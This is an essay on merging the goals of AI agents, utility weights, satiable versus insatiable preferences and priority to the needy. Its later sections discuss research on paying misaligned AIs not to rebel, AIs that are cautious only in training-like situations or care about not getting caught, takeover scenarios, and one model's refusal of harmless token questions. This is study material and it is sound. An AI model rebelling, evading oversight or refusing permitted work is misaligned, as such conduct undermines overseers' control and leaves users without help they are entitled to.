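# Need, diminishing returns and priority to the worse off when artificial agents have unbounded goals

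## Merging goals: utility functions, weights and three reasons to favour the needy

When agents want different things from the same resources, they can fight over them, divide them, or agree to pursue a merged objective, which is a single goal built from the goals of each agent. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed merged objectives since at least 2008, mostly as a way for very capable AI systems to avoid war. Any merger has to give each goal a weight, a number that sets how much the goal counts. People who share things out among other people often give extra to the needy. Their reasons may or may not carry over to artificial agents, some of which may want only a little while others always want more. That question draws on economics and moral philosophy much older than AI.

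### Merging instead of fighting

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the mailing list SL4, compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm don't quite serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging would suit AI systems much better than it suits firms. Two systems would build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scales of how strongly each agent prefers outcomes), and give it all their information and assets. Each would need to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily become one agent this way.

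The essayist Scott Alexander illustrates merging goals with an example quoted in *values handshakes*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. A war would waste resources on arms, might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. If both can predict the result, fighting is also pointless. So if the paperclip AI would win with 60% probability, both rewrite themselves as a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to a treaty that splits space in half, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best.

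In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers more immediate cases, such as two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together, or a couple whose household robot receives conflicting commands. If it is too hard for the parties to agree on what the shared machine should do, they will use separate machines that compete.

All of this is theory, and it assumes that a system has a goal that someone can extract and average with another. A goal spread through a neural network may not be easy to separate out. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, treats merging utility functions as just one example of how AIs might coordinate easily, which seems the right emphasis. Every form of compromise still requires some way of deciding how much each goal should count.

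In these stories, an agent's weight depends on its power. An agent that could destroy half of what the other cares about can bargain for a larger weight without carrying out the threat. Being needy does not in itself increase an agent's weight, so anyone who wants the needy to get more must give a separate reason.

### What a weight does

The usual formula for a merged objective is a weighted sum. For two agents with utility functions U1 and U2, the merged agent maximises w1·U1 + w2·U2. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, trace this recommendation to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi and explain why the sum is so widely used. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. This is because a machine can pick at random between two policies,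 so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. On a graph, the achievable pairs of expected utilities therefore fill a shape with no dents. Each point on the upper-right edge is the furthest point in some direction, and that direction gives the two weights. The argument shows that weights exist for every Pareto-optimal policy, but it doesn't determine which of these policies to choose.

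Critch and Russell's own contribution concerns parties who disagree about the facts. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Each therefore expects a utility of 27 from a robot that gives everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything to Bob if it is green, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can follow this policy, because the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility. An efficient robot has to shift priority over time towards whoever predicted its observations better. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, and the difficulties over need already arise in that simpler case.

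How a merged objective divides resources also depends on both the weights and the shape of each agent's utility function. Suppose one unit of resources makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the merged objective is 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. Each unit adds more as a paperclip (0.6) than as a thumbtack (0.4), so the successor makes only paperclips. To get Alexander's mix, the two AIs would have to write the division into the deal or draw lots for the whole universe at odds of 60 to 40. If each agent instead valued its product by a logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, the same weights would split 1,000 units almost exactly 600 to 400.

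### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

A utility function gets its numbers from choices between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between 40 units of resources for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, the utility of 40 units must be exactly halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100. If 0 units score 0 and 100 units score 1, then 40 units score 0.5. If they score 3 and 17 instead, 40 units score 10. Both scales predict the same choice in every gamble. The general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states as a representation theorem, is that preferences obeying certain axioms fix a utility function only "up to positive affine transformation". This means that multiplying the whole function by a positive number and adding any constant gives a function that describes the same agent.

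For one agent, the choice of zero and unit doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares it to the choice between centimetres and inches. But the unit matters when two agents' utilities are added together. Multiplying one agent's function by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten. The choice of zero still doesn't affect how the sum ranks outcomes, because adding a constant to one agent's utility changes the total equally for every outcome. So a weight of 0.4 means nothing until someone specifies the utility scale it multiplies, and the sum is undefined until the agents have a common unit.

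The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that if utilities cannot be compared between individuals and there are at least three options, no method of ranking the options for the group satisfies a short list of modest conditions. These include that unanimous preferences prevail and that no single individual dictates the ranking. Some methods satisfy all the conditions if units of utility can be compared between individuals.

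Agents who merely bargain don't need a common scale for their utilities. They can pick an efficient deal directly and then work out the weights it implies on whatever scales they use, so the weights only describe the deal. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* has a section headed "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare", which fairly describes such weights. An arbiter who wants to give an agent more because it is needy does need a common scale, because the claim that one agent gains more than another, or is worse off, compares the two. One candidate is a zero-one scale, which runs from each agent's worst available outcome to its best.

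### Ceilings, satiation and diminishing returns

*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, another forum essay, treats utility as a function of the resources an agent controls, measured by how good an outcome the agent could reach with them. On this view, goals differ in three properties that people often confuse. A function is bounded if its values have a finite ceiling. A goal is satiable if it gains nothing from resources beyond some finite amount, and insatiable if more always helps, however little. Returns diminish if each further unit adds less than the one before. The five functions below show how these properties differ, where x is the amount of resources and s and α are positive constants.

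| Utility of x units | Ceiling | Satiable? | Returns | Rate of gain at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x/s, 1) | 1, reached at x = s | Yes, at s | Constant up to s, then none | 1/s, then 0 |
| 1 − e^(−αx) | 1, never reached | No | Diminishing | αe^(−αx) |
| log(1 + x) | None | No | Diminishing | 1/(1 + x) |
| x | None | No | Constant | 1 |
| x² | None | No | Increasing | 2x |

The function 1 − e^(−αx) is the one most likely to mislead, because it has a ceiling and yet an agent maximising it always wants more. With α at 0.01, an agent holding 100 units scores about 0.63, and an agent holding 1,000 scores about 0.99995. The score never reaches 1, because e^(−αx) keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so every extra unit still adds something. The agent would therefore take even the last unit in the universe if it gave up nothing by doing so.

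The logarithm goes wrong in the other direction, because it has no ceiling. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used it to measure what a sum of money is worth to the person who has it, and it has become the standard example of diminishing returns. At 1,000 units, log(1 + x) is about 6.9. Raising it by one point takes a total of about 2,720 units, and raising it by another takes a total of about 7,400. Each point requires roughly 2.7 times as many units as the one before, but any score can be reached with enough units. Diminishing returns alone therefore give no reason to expect a ceiling, let alone an agent that is content with what it has.

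Satiation does not require gains to shrink gradually, either. An agent with the goal min(x/s, 1) gains as much from the last unit it can use as from the first, and nothing from any unit after that. The x² at the bottom of the table represents agents that value each unit more the more they already have. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls such agents convex, and those with diminishing returns concave. It treats humans as mostly concave and leaves open which kind advanced AIs would be.

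### A thousand units among three agents

A small example can illustrate most of the argument. Three agents, A, B and C, start with nothing, and any of them can use the 1,000 units of resources available. A is satisfied at 10 units and B at 100, and up to those points each unit does them equal good. C's goal is linear, so each unit adds as much to it as the last, no matter how many C already has.

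A natural scoring gives A min(x/10, 1) and B min(x/100, 1), so that 1 means complete satisfaction for both. C can never be completely satisfied, so 1 cannot have that meaning for C. Its score is kx, where the conversion rate k is the utility C gets from one unit of resources on the common scale. C's preferences do not determine k.

If the three scores are added with equal weights, the best allocation depends on k, which sets the scale of C's score. If k is 0.001, a unit is worth 0.1 to A, 0.01 to B and 0.001 to C, so the largest total comes from satisfying A, then B, and giving C the remaining 890. If k is 1, a unit is worth ten times as much to C as to A, so C gets all 1,000. C wants exactly the same things in both cases, but the change of scale moves A and B from full satisfaction to nothing.

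### Three reasons to favour the needy

One reason to give to those who have little is that the same amount of a resource does them more good. A meal matters more to a hungry person than to someone who has just eaten, and a given sum of money matters more to people who have less. Moving resources to where they do more good raises the total benefit. This is an argument from efficiency and gives no special importance to the poor as such, so if a resource did more good for the rich, the same argument would favour giving it to them.

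Another reason to favour the needy is prioritarianism, the view that gains to the worse off matter more morally, even when they are no larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit took from Thomas Nagel. A parent can move to the suburbs, which would be better for a healthy child, or to the city, where a second child could get treatment for a serious condition. Parfit put the children's well-being at 25 and 9 in the suburbs, and at 20 and 10 in the city. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 to 30, but a parent who gives enough priority to the worse-off child still chooses the city, where that child gains 1 and the other loses 5. Prioritarians express this by applying a function with diminishing returns to each person's well-being before adding up the results. This diminishing moral value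 of well-being is in addition to any diminishing returns in how much resources improve people's lives.

The third reason is need: some people lack something they must have. A diabetic needs insulin, and a rich and cheerful diabetic needs it as much as a poor one does. This claim is about what happens to the person without insulin. It does not depend on how much good the insulin would do compared with some other use, or on how well the person's life is going overall. The closest formal theory is the sufficiency view, which holds that bringing everyone up to an adequate level matters most. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives anyone below that level absolute priority over anyone above it.

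Among humans, the three reasons usually favour the same person, because people have similar bodies and appetites. Someone who is starving gains most from a meal, is badly off, and needs to eat. The literature on prioritarianism also relies on this similarity, since it generally assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that the population consists of human persons. Artificial agents may lack this similarity entirely. In principle, their goals can have any of the shapes in the table. A utility function also describes what an agent would choose, which may differ from how well its life goes, if it has a life that can go well or badly.

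Suppose A has its 10 units, B its 100 and C the other 890, and someone finds one more unit. Efficiency is a reason to give it to C, since A and B can gain nothing from it. Priority is also a reason to give it to C, but whether C counts as badly off when it already has 89% of the original stock depends on a scale that nobody has yet justified. Need may be no reason to favour C, because it is hard to name any harm C would suffer without its 891st unit.

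## Whether AI goals will be satiable, linear or insatiable

Agents like C matter only if real AI systems turn out to have goals like C's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that almost any advanced AI will always want more. They argue this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their short answer is "Probably not."

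### One insatiable wish in a mixture

Yudkowsky and Soares call the wish for oxygen satiable, because a diver whose scuba gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with plenty of air doesn't stockpile oxygen canisters. They call the wish to make the world better insatiable, because there is always more to do. A person with both wishes has insatiable preferences overall. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complicated preferences. Even if nearly all of them could be satisfied, perhaps with the output of a single nuclear power plant, one insatiable preference would be enough to make the AI want all other resources too.

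An agent's total score keeps rising with resources if one part of it keeps rising and no other part has to fall, so a single insatiable wish makes the agent insatiable. But that wish can be very weak. Suppose A, who was satisfied at 10 units, acquires a faint second wish. A still gains 0.1 from each of its first 10 units, and now gains 0.0001 from every unit after that. If we add the three agents' scores with equal weights and C gains 0.001 per unit, the best division is still 10 units to A, 100 to B and 890 to C, because each unit beyond A's first 10 is worth ten times as much to C as to A. Without C, A would get those 890 units too, because B has no use for them.

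Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind the situation without C. They compare humanity to chimpanzees, which people have endangered mostly without malice, because people want land and wood. An AI that gives no weight to human goals would take what humans need, even for its weakest wish. In a merged objective the other goals have weight, so a weak wish gets only what nobody else can put to better use.

A faint wish can become important if the stock of resources is large. Over the 990 units beyond A's first 10, the second wish can add at most 0.099, about a tenth of what the first 10 gave. Over a million units it would add nearly 100, and A's original goal would matter little by comparison. This happens because the second wish is linear; with a ceiling of 0.05, it would stay faint however many galaxies were available. The mixture argument therefore shows that an AI would probably take resources if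 doing so required no sacrifice. Showing that the AI would sacrifice much for them also requires the leftover wish to be unbounded or to have a high ceiling.

### Certainty and defence

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two other ways for a goal that looks satiable to make an AI want ever more resources. An AI that can never be certain it has reached its goal will use more and more resources to reduce its doubt. And an AI that wants to protect something until the end of time will gather matter for defences, in case distant aliens arrive in millions of years. Even an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red would do both, making extra sure that the car was red and then building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

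The value of becoming more certain is capped by the agent's initial doubt. Suppose the car-painting AI is 99% sure that the car is red, and every 10 units of resources it uses for checking halve the remaining doubt. After 100 units, the doubt is about one in 100,000. The AI would still like the other 900 units, but together they could add no more than 0.00001 to its score, where a red car counts as 1. If fighting for them carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the car, it would lower the AI's expected score. An AI that wants resources only for certainty would therefore take them when doing so requires almost no effort and carries almost no risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be in that position. On their account, it would give up a little by leaving humans alone, and would need a reason to do so.

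An AI can want far more resources to defend its goal than to remove small doubts about whether the goal has been met. If it values a car being red equally in every century, it has much more to lose from an attack in the distant future than from a slight chance that the car isn't red today. This applies only if the goal has no time limit. An AI that wants the car red by Friday gains nothing from protecting it for a million years after that.

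### Utility functions with no appetite for resources

A more general argument often lies behind these, but its last step doesn't follow. The argument is that a useful AI won't make choices that others can exploit, so it will act as if it maximises some utility function, and anything that maximises a utility function will want resources. But a utility function can score anything, including the agent's own actions, and many utility functions give no credit for resources. The standard example is a robot that only twitches, which maximises a function that gives 1 for twitching and 0 for everything else.

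A system can be useful without having a goal that more resources would always serve better. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human, yet it would gain nothing from seizing extra hardware between games. A trading system that scores 1 whenever it makes the legal trade a pure profit-seeker would choose, and 0 otherwise, would earn money for its owner, but a larger fortune would not raise its score. Even a goal about resources can be satiable. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a formal version of homeostasis, the tendency of an animal to keep its internal state near a set point. The agent's utility is the negative of its distance from the set point, so a surplus lowers its utility just as a shortage does.

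These examples show that rationality alone doesn't make an agent hungry for resources, but they don't show which utility functions training will produce. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns: an agent does the best things first, and the best things run out. But it adds that developers who train a system by reward may have to give extra reward for small late improvements to keep it trying, which could cancel the diminishing returns. It guesses that human utility becomes linear at the extremes, once people have their own surroundings in order and altruism takes over. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same mixture of satiable wants and a remaining linear one.

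### Preferences that cost little to satisfy

If the satiable part accounted for most of what an AI wants, the rest might matter less. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says it is quite plausible that some unintended preferences will take few resources to satisfy. His main candidate is an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could simply give it that score. He compares this desire to hunger, which can drive almost anyone to lie or steal but takes little to relieve.

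Other preferences would be hard to satisfy. Mallen lists wanting to cause direct harm, to have influence over the versions of a model that a company deploys, and to affect things that happen far away or in the distant future. The AI's reason for wanting something also matters. An AI that wants a high score for its own sake is easy to satisfy, but one that wants scores that bring it long-term power is hard to satisfy.

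The essay also treats satisfaction as a matter of degree. Developers look for a payment that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the favourite is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99. The AI may still want more, but no cheap outcome would be worth more than an extra 0.01 to it.

Mallen warns that if 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves the AI with only its ambition to work for. It would then act almost as if it were wholly ambitious, except that it would still care a lot about not getting caught. How much this caution restrains it depends on whether the value it places on its ambition is bounded. Suppose the AI has a secure utility of 0.9 and can pursue its ambition only by risking all of it. If the ambition can add at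 most 0.1, the AI would try only if its chance of success were above 90%. If the value is linear in what the AI gains and the prize is large enough, a far smaller chance would be enough.

### Training a ceiling into the goal

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper that the research organisation Forethought published in June, starts from the view that it may be extremely hard to train AIs not to want resources at all. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them, and many training tasks reward acquiring them. The paper proposes to shape this drive instead, by training AIs to treat money, computing power and similar resources as having sharply diminishing returns. The target is a utility function over the AI's wealth w in dollars, counting the present value of its future payments:

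u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The constant α, which is 0.01 in the paper's main example, sets how quickly returns diminish. The curve approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so the AI always wants more, although its 395th dollar adds only about a fiftieth as much as its first.

The paper uses this function to work out how little developers could pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI an arbitrarily large fortune and otherwise brings it nothing. Because u never exceeds 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, the developers promise it x dollars, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. At $394, cooperating is worth 0.50008, so the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the fortune. A linear AI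 facing the same odds would cooperate only if promised about 98% of the fortune.

The ceiling makes long shots unattractive, but it doesn't deter an AI that is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid. Such an AI will rebel whatever the offer, and *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that extremely powerful systems could be in this position. The payment needed also depends on α. With α at 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the payment it needs in the same example rises to about $3.94 million.

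The paper argues that an AI with a linear goal, such as making paperclips, will treat resources linearly too, provided that each unit of resources makes one paperclip, the AI knows this, and it acts on its goals. If training on small gambles makes it cautious about resources, the training must therefore leave it mistaken or irrational, or change how it values paperclips. Being mistaken or irrational would hurt its performance in the rest of its training, so the paper conjectures that its values will change. An AI might also be cautious only in situations that look like training, which the paper treats as a serious risk.

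Forethought's researchers also consider whether an AI might reason its way out of such preferences. They grant that preferring a probable gain of $394 to a slightly less probable gain of the universe looks unwise, but argue that the AI would have none of the usual reasons to change. Its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so no series of trades that it would accept could leave it with a certain loss. Many risk-averse agents would turn down a single favourable bet but take a hundred of them, because the wins and losses average out, and this gives them a reason to start accepting each bet. An agent with a constant α has no such reason, because if it rejects each of several independent bets, it also rejects the whole set. Nor does it become more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

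This is a good argument that an AI with exactly these preferences would keep them. It gives less assurance about an AI that only approximates them, and *Risk-Averse AIs* doesn't expect real systems to do more than that. The mixture argument shows how a tiny error could matter. If the utility function also had a linear part worth a trillionth of a point per dollar, the AI would make practically the same choices as before when prizes are below $1,000, the range the paper suggests for training. But once a successful rebellion is worth more than about $20 billion, the AI would prefer a 50% chance of success to a 51% chance of any modest payment. An appendix to the paper argues more generally that if utility has no ceiling, some prize will always be large enough to make the AI rebel.

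### Experiments on language models

Training can move a language model's choices in the intended direction, at least between gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at very high stakes. The results bear on whether a ceiling learned from small sums would hold for enormous ones. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which cites the study, describes the carry-over as substantial but imperfect. If the worry is that part of the model's goals will stay linear, the imperfection matters most.

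*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reached a similar result with Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, using training meant to instil a general trait. The volume of training text mattered far more than any other choice. The study leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for developers to buy the model's cooperation. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that further training shifts a model towards a chosen utility function, while the effects of prompt instructions mostly fail to generalise to new cases.

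Models also have risk attitudes that nobody intended. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest makes them more cautious. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8% fall in its risk appetite.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026). In one experiment, models chose between a coin flip and a sure amount. The coin flip paid either 50% below or 50% above its average prize, and the sure amount lay between the two. The researchers tried 41 sure amounts, asked about each 50 times, and looked for the point where a model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. The average prize ranged from $10 to $10 million. A model that values money linearly switches at the average, and a model for which money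 has diminishing returns switches at a lower amount.

The table shows how far below the average each model's switching point was, and what that implies for a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. The last three rows are calculated for comparison, with each function applied to the prize alone.

| Chooser | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Sure sum as good as $5m or $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
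| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | Under 4% either way | Under 4% either way | $9.6m to $10.4m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | $9.2m |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5m |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6m |
| log x (no ceiling) | 13% | 13% | $8.7m |
| −1/x (has a ceiling) | 25% | 25% | $7.5m |
| 1 − e^(−0.01x) (has a ceiling) | About 1% | 50% | $5,000,069 |

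None of the models comes close to the Forethought target, which barely changes how an agent treats a $10 gamble but makes it prefer almost any sure sum to a $10 million one. Most show mild diminishing returns that grow slowly with the stakes. The comparison rows show that these results are weak evidence about whether a model's utility has a ceiling. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 chooses roughly like a logarithm, which has no ceiling, and Claude Sonnet 5 chooses roughly like −1/x, which never rises above zero. A gap of nine percentage points on a hypothetical coin flip separates the two functions, and neither model fits its function at lower stakes.

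### What choices about money can show

Mikaelson and colleagues note that their method can't separate two reasons for taking the sure amount. A chooser may dislike risk itself, or may have little use for a larger sum. Only the second reason concerns how much good the resources do, but a utility function of the kind Forethought proposes combines both in one curve. A chooser may also be pessimistic about the odds. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to rule out this third explanation by separating what a model believes about a situation from what it decides.

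Many answers may reflect calculation more than preference. Newer models increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest, whatever the prize is. When Mikaelson and colleagues analysed explanations for choices of the higher average, the share of explanations from OpenAI's GPT models that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. They also told models that the tokens they won would determine how many extra GPU cores (computing hardware) they received. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose as before, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious. If a model multiplies probabilities by numbers in the same way for dollars and processors, its choices are weak evidence of whether it wants either.

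Context can also determine whether a model treats gains as having diminishing returns. In one scenario, a model managing a teachers' pension fund chose between a sure 6% return and a coin flip between 12% and 2%. Claude Opus 5 took the 6%, explaining that a surplus beyond the promised pensions has "real but bounded value" while a shortfall does lasting harm. It was applying diminishing returns on the teachers' behalf. In scenarios where a low outcome set off a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, models that avoided the gamble kept doing so however the researchers reworded the question.

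Questions about the model's own standing bear more directly on its goals, if it has any. One question offered a choice between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a coin flip between 80 and 10. In a sample answer, Claude Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a guaranteed 34 instead, and in their sample answers they calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens were worth nothing.

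Questions about money are a poor test of whether a model's goals are satiable. The model's training data contains many human lottery experiments, which its answers may imitate, and it usually can't spend its winnings on anything it might want. It may also recognise that it is being tested. Even sincere answers describe its utility curve only over the sums in the questions, here up to $15 million, and goals over planets or galaxies depend on the curve's shape far beyond that.

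Lotteries also don't show when a model has had enough. Redwood Research's procedure comes closer, because it involves finding a payment that suffices and then making it. Mallen reports trying it twice on Claude Opus 4.6. Once the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task. The other time it declined to choose, and it generally denied having preferences of its own.

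## Diminishing marginal utility: when satisfying the satiable first gives the most satisfaction

Suppose an arbiter knows the exact shape of every agent's goal, which the experiments on language models could not establish, and has put all the scores on one scale. The arbiter gets the largest total by giving each unit to whichever agent gains most from it. This is the exact form of the efficiency argument for favouring the needy.

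### Filling the cheapest agents first

In the division with the highest total satisfaction, moving a unit to another agent wouldn't raise the total. If no agent has increasing returns, the arbiter can reach this division by handing out units one at a time, each to the agent who gains most from it at that moment. An agent's later units never add more than its earlier ones, so the arbiter never needs to reverse an earlier choice.

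On a zero-one scale, C's conversion rate is 0.001 because C can use all 1,000 units, though using this scale for an agent like C is open to dispute. On that scale, a unit is worth ten times as much to B as to C, and ten times as much to A as to B, so the arbiter satisfies A and B first, as before.

| Division | A | B | C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill A, then B, rest to C | 10 | 100 | 890 | 1 + 1 + 0.89 = 2.89 |
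| Equal split | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 1 + 1 + 0.33 = 2.33 |
| Everything to C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The equal split produces less satisfaction than the filling rule because A and B have no use for about 557 of the units they receive. Giving everything to C is even worse, because the last 110 units add only 0.11 to C's score while A and B get nothing.

C comes last in the queue but ends up with 89% of the resources, because the agents ahead of it want so little. If the agents gained at the same rates but the stock were only 60 units, A would get 10, B would get 50 and C would get nothing. An agent's share therefore depends almost entirely on its place in the queue when resources are scarce, and on how much it wants when they are plentiful.

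In 1944 the economist Abba Lerner used diminishing returns to argue that a society should divide a fixed income equally if it wants the greatest total satisfaction. This follows if everyone has the same curve, because they then gain equally from one more pound only when they have the same number of pounds. It does not follow for A, B and C, whose curves differ. The forum essay *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* argues that on this view sharing is only a way of avoiding waste. An arbiter who cares only about the total may have no reason to share when one creature's returns never diminish.

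A comment under the essay describes the opposite case. People with severe illnesses may need thousands of dollars for things that others get almost free, such as being able to walk. Because they gain less satisfaction per dollar, an arbiter using the filling rule would serve them last. The rule puts A ahead of B for the same reason, since A needs a tenth as much as B to be satisfied. It favours agents who need little to be satisfied, who are often but not always the ones people would call needy.

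The unit-by-unit method can also fail if any agent has increasing returns. Suppose C gains 1 from every unit, and a fourth agent's utility is x²/100. The fourth agent's first unit adds only 0.01, so the arbiter gives that unit to C, and every later unit for the same reason, for a total utility of 1,000. Giving the whole stock to the fourth agent would have produced 10,000. With increasing returns, the arbiter has to compare complete ways of dividing the stock, and the best one often gives everything to a single agent.

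### How much power it takes to jump the queue

If the merged objective weights each agent by its power, the arbiter multiplies each agent's gain per unit by its weight before comparing them. If A and B each keep a weight of 1, raising C's weight to as much as 10 changes nothing. Above 10, a unit is worth more with C than with B, so C takes all 100 of B's units and has 990. Above 100, C also takes A's units and has the whole stock. C therefore needs more than 83% of the total weight to take B's units and more than 98% to take A's.

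Put more simply, a satiable agent competing with C gets everything it wants if the ratio of its weight to C's is larger than the fraction of the stock it wants. A wants 1% of the stock, so it needs a little more than 1% of C's weight.

This makes merging attractive to both sides even if war uses up no resources. Suppose only A and C are competing, A has a 2% chance of winning a war for all 1,000 units, and they can merge with weights of 2 and 98. If they fought, A's expected score would be 0.02 and C's would be 0.98. If they merge, A gets its 10 units and scores 1, and C gets 990 and scores 0.99. C does better by giving up 10 units for certain than by taking a 2% risk of losing all 1,000.

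If A's chance of winning is only 0.5%, its weight falls below the threshold and the merged agent gives it nothing. A would do better to fight for its expected 0.005. Setting weights equal to chances of victory can therefore leave a weak agent worse off than war would, and a weak agent that understood this would refuse to merge.

The sudden drop from everything to nothing happens because A and B gain the same amount from each unit until they are satisfied. Suppose instead that B's gains shrink steadily, from 0.02 for the first unit to nothing at the hundredth, so that 100 units still bring it to a score of 1. Then with a weight of 1, C would take the last 5 of B's units. With a weight of 10 it would take half of them, and B would lose everything only when C's weight reached 20. An agent that is satiated gradually therefore starts losing units at a lower weight than one with constant gains,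 but it takes a higher weight to leave it with none.

### What happens when there is more to share

B and A are content with fixed amounts, so growth does them no harm. An agent with diminishing returns but no point of satisfaction is in a different position. Suppose one agent's utility is log(1 + x), C gets the other y units, and an arbiter maximises

log(1 + x) + k·y

where k is C's conversion rate. The arbiter gives the logarithmic agent units until the next one would add no more than it would with C, which happens when 1/(1 + x) = k. For any k below 1, the logarithmic agent therefore gets 1/k − 1 units, provided there are that many. The size of the stock doesn't appear in the answer.

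With k at 0.01, the logarithmic agent gets 99 units whether the stock is 1,000 units (9.9%) or a million (about 0.01%), and every further unit that anyone discovers goes to C. The agent's score is 4.6 in both cases, although the whole million would have given it 13.8. A satiable agent that wanted only 99 units would have lost nothing. This result depends on k staying fixed while the stock grows; on a scale where C's gain per unit falls as the stock rises, the logarithmic agent's amount would grow too.

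The vanishing share also requires the other agent to be linear. If both were logarithmic, they would keep almost the same shares at any size of stock, and growth would make them less inclined to fight. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could change the incentives for conflict, considers two actors who each start with half of a stock that they can expect to grow a thousandfold. With logarithmic utility, an equal share of the new total is worth a gain of 6.9 to each, and 90% would be worth 7.5. An actor would therefore try for the larger share only if the chance of being left with what it started with were below about 8%. A linear actor would try for it if that chance were below about 44%.

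Agents with diminishing returns can grow rich together fairly peacefully. But if one agent's utility is linear in resources, an arbiter who adds up scores at a fixed rate will leave the others only a tiny share of the total. Whether they would accept that depends on what they could get by bargaining.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing things between two parties that doesn't require measuring their utilities on a common scale. A party's gain from a deal is its utility under the deal minus its utility if talks break down. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

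The lecture slides of the economist Martin Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, set out four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

- No other achievable deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are identical, they get equal utilities.
- Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function makes no difference to the deal.
- If some deals that the parties didn't choose become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

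The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that a breakdown gives each party 0 and the Nash deal gives each 1/2, which the third condition permits. No achievable pair of utilities can then add up to more than 1, because mixing a little of a pair with a larger sum into the Nash deal would give a product above 1/4, and the Nash deal already has the largest product. All the achievable pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose best equal point is (1/2, 1/2). The first two conditions select that point from the larger set, and the fourth keeps it when only the achievable pairs remain.

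Osborne's slides also connect the rule to haggling in which two parties take turns making offers, with a small chance that talks collapse after each refusal. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. The breakdown point is then what each party gets if talks collapse by accident, which may differ from what it could get by walking away.

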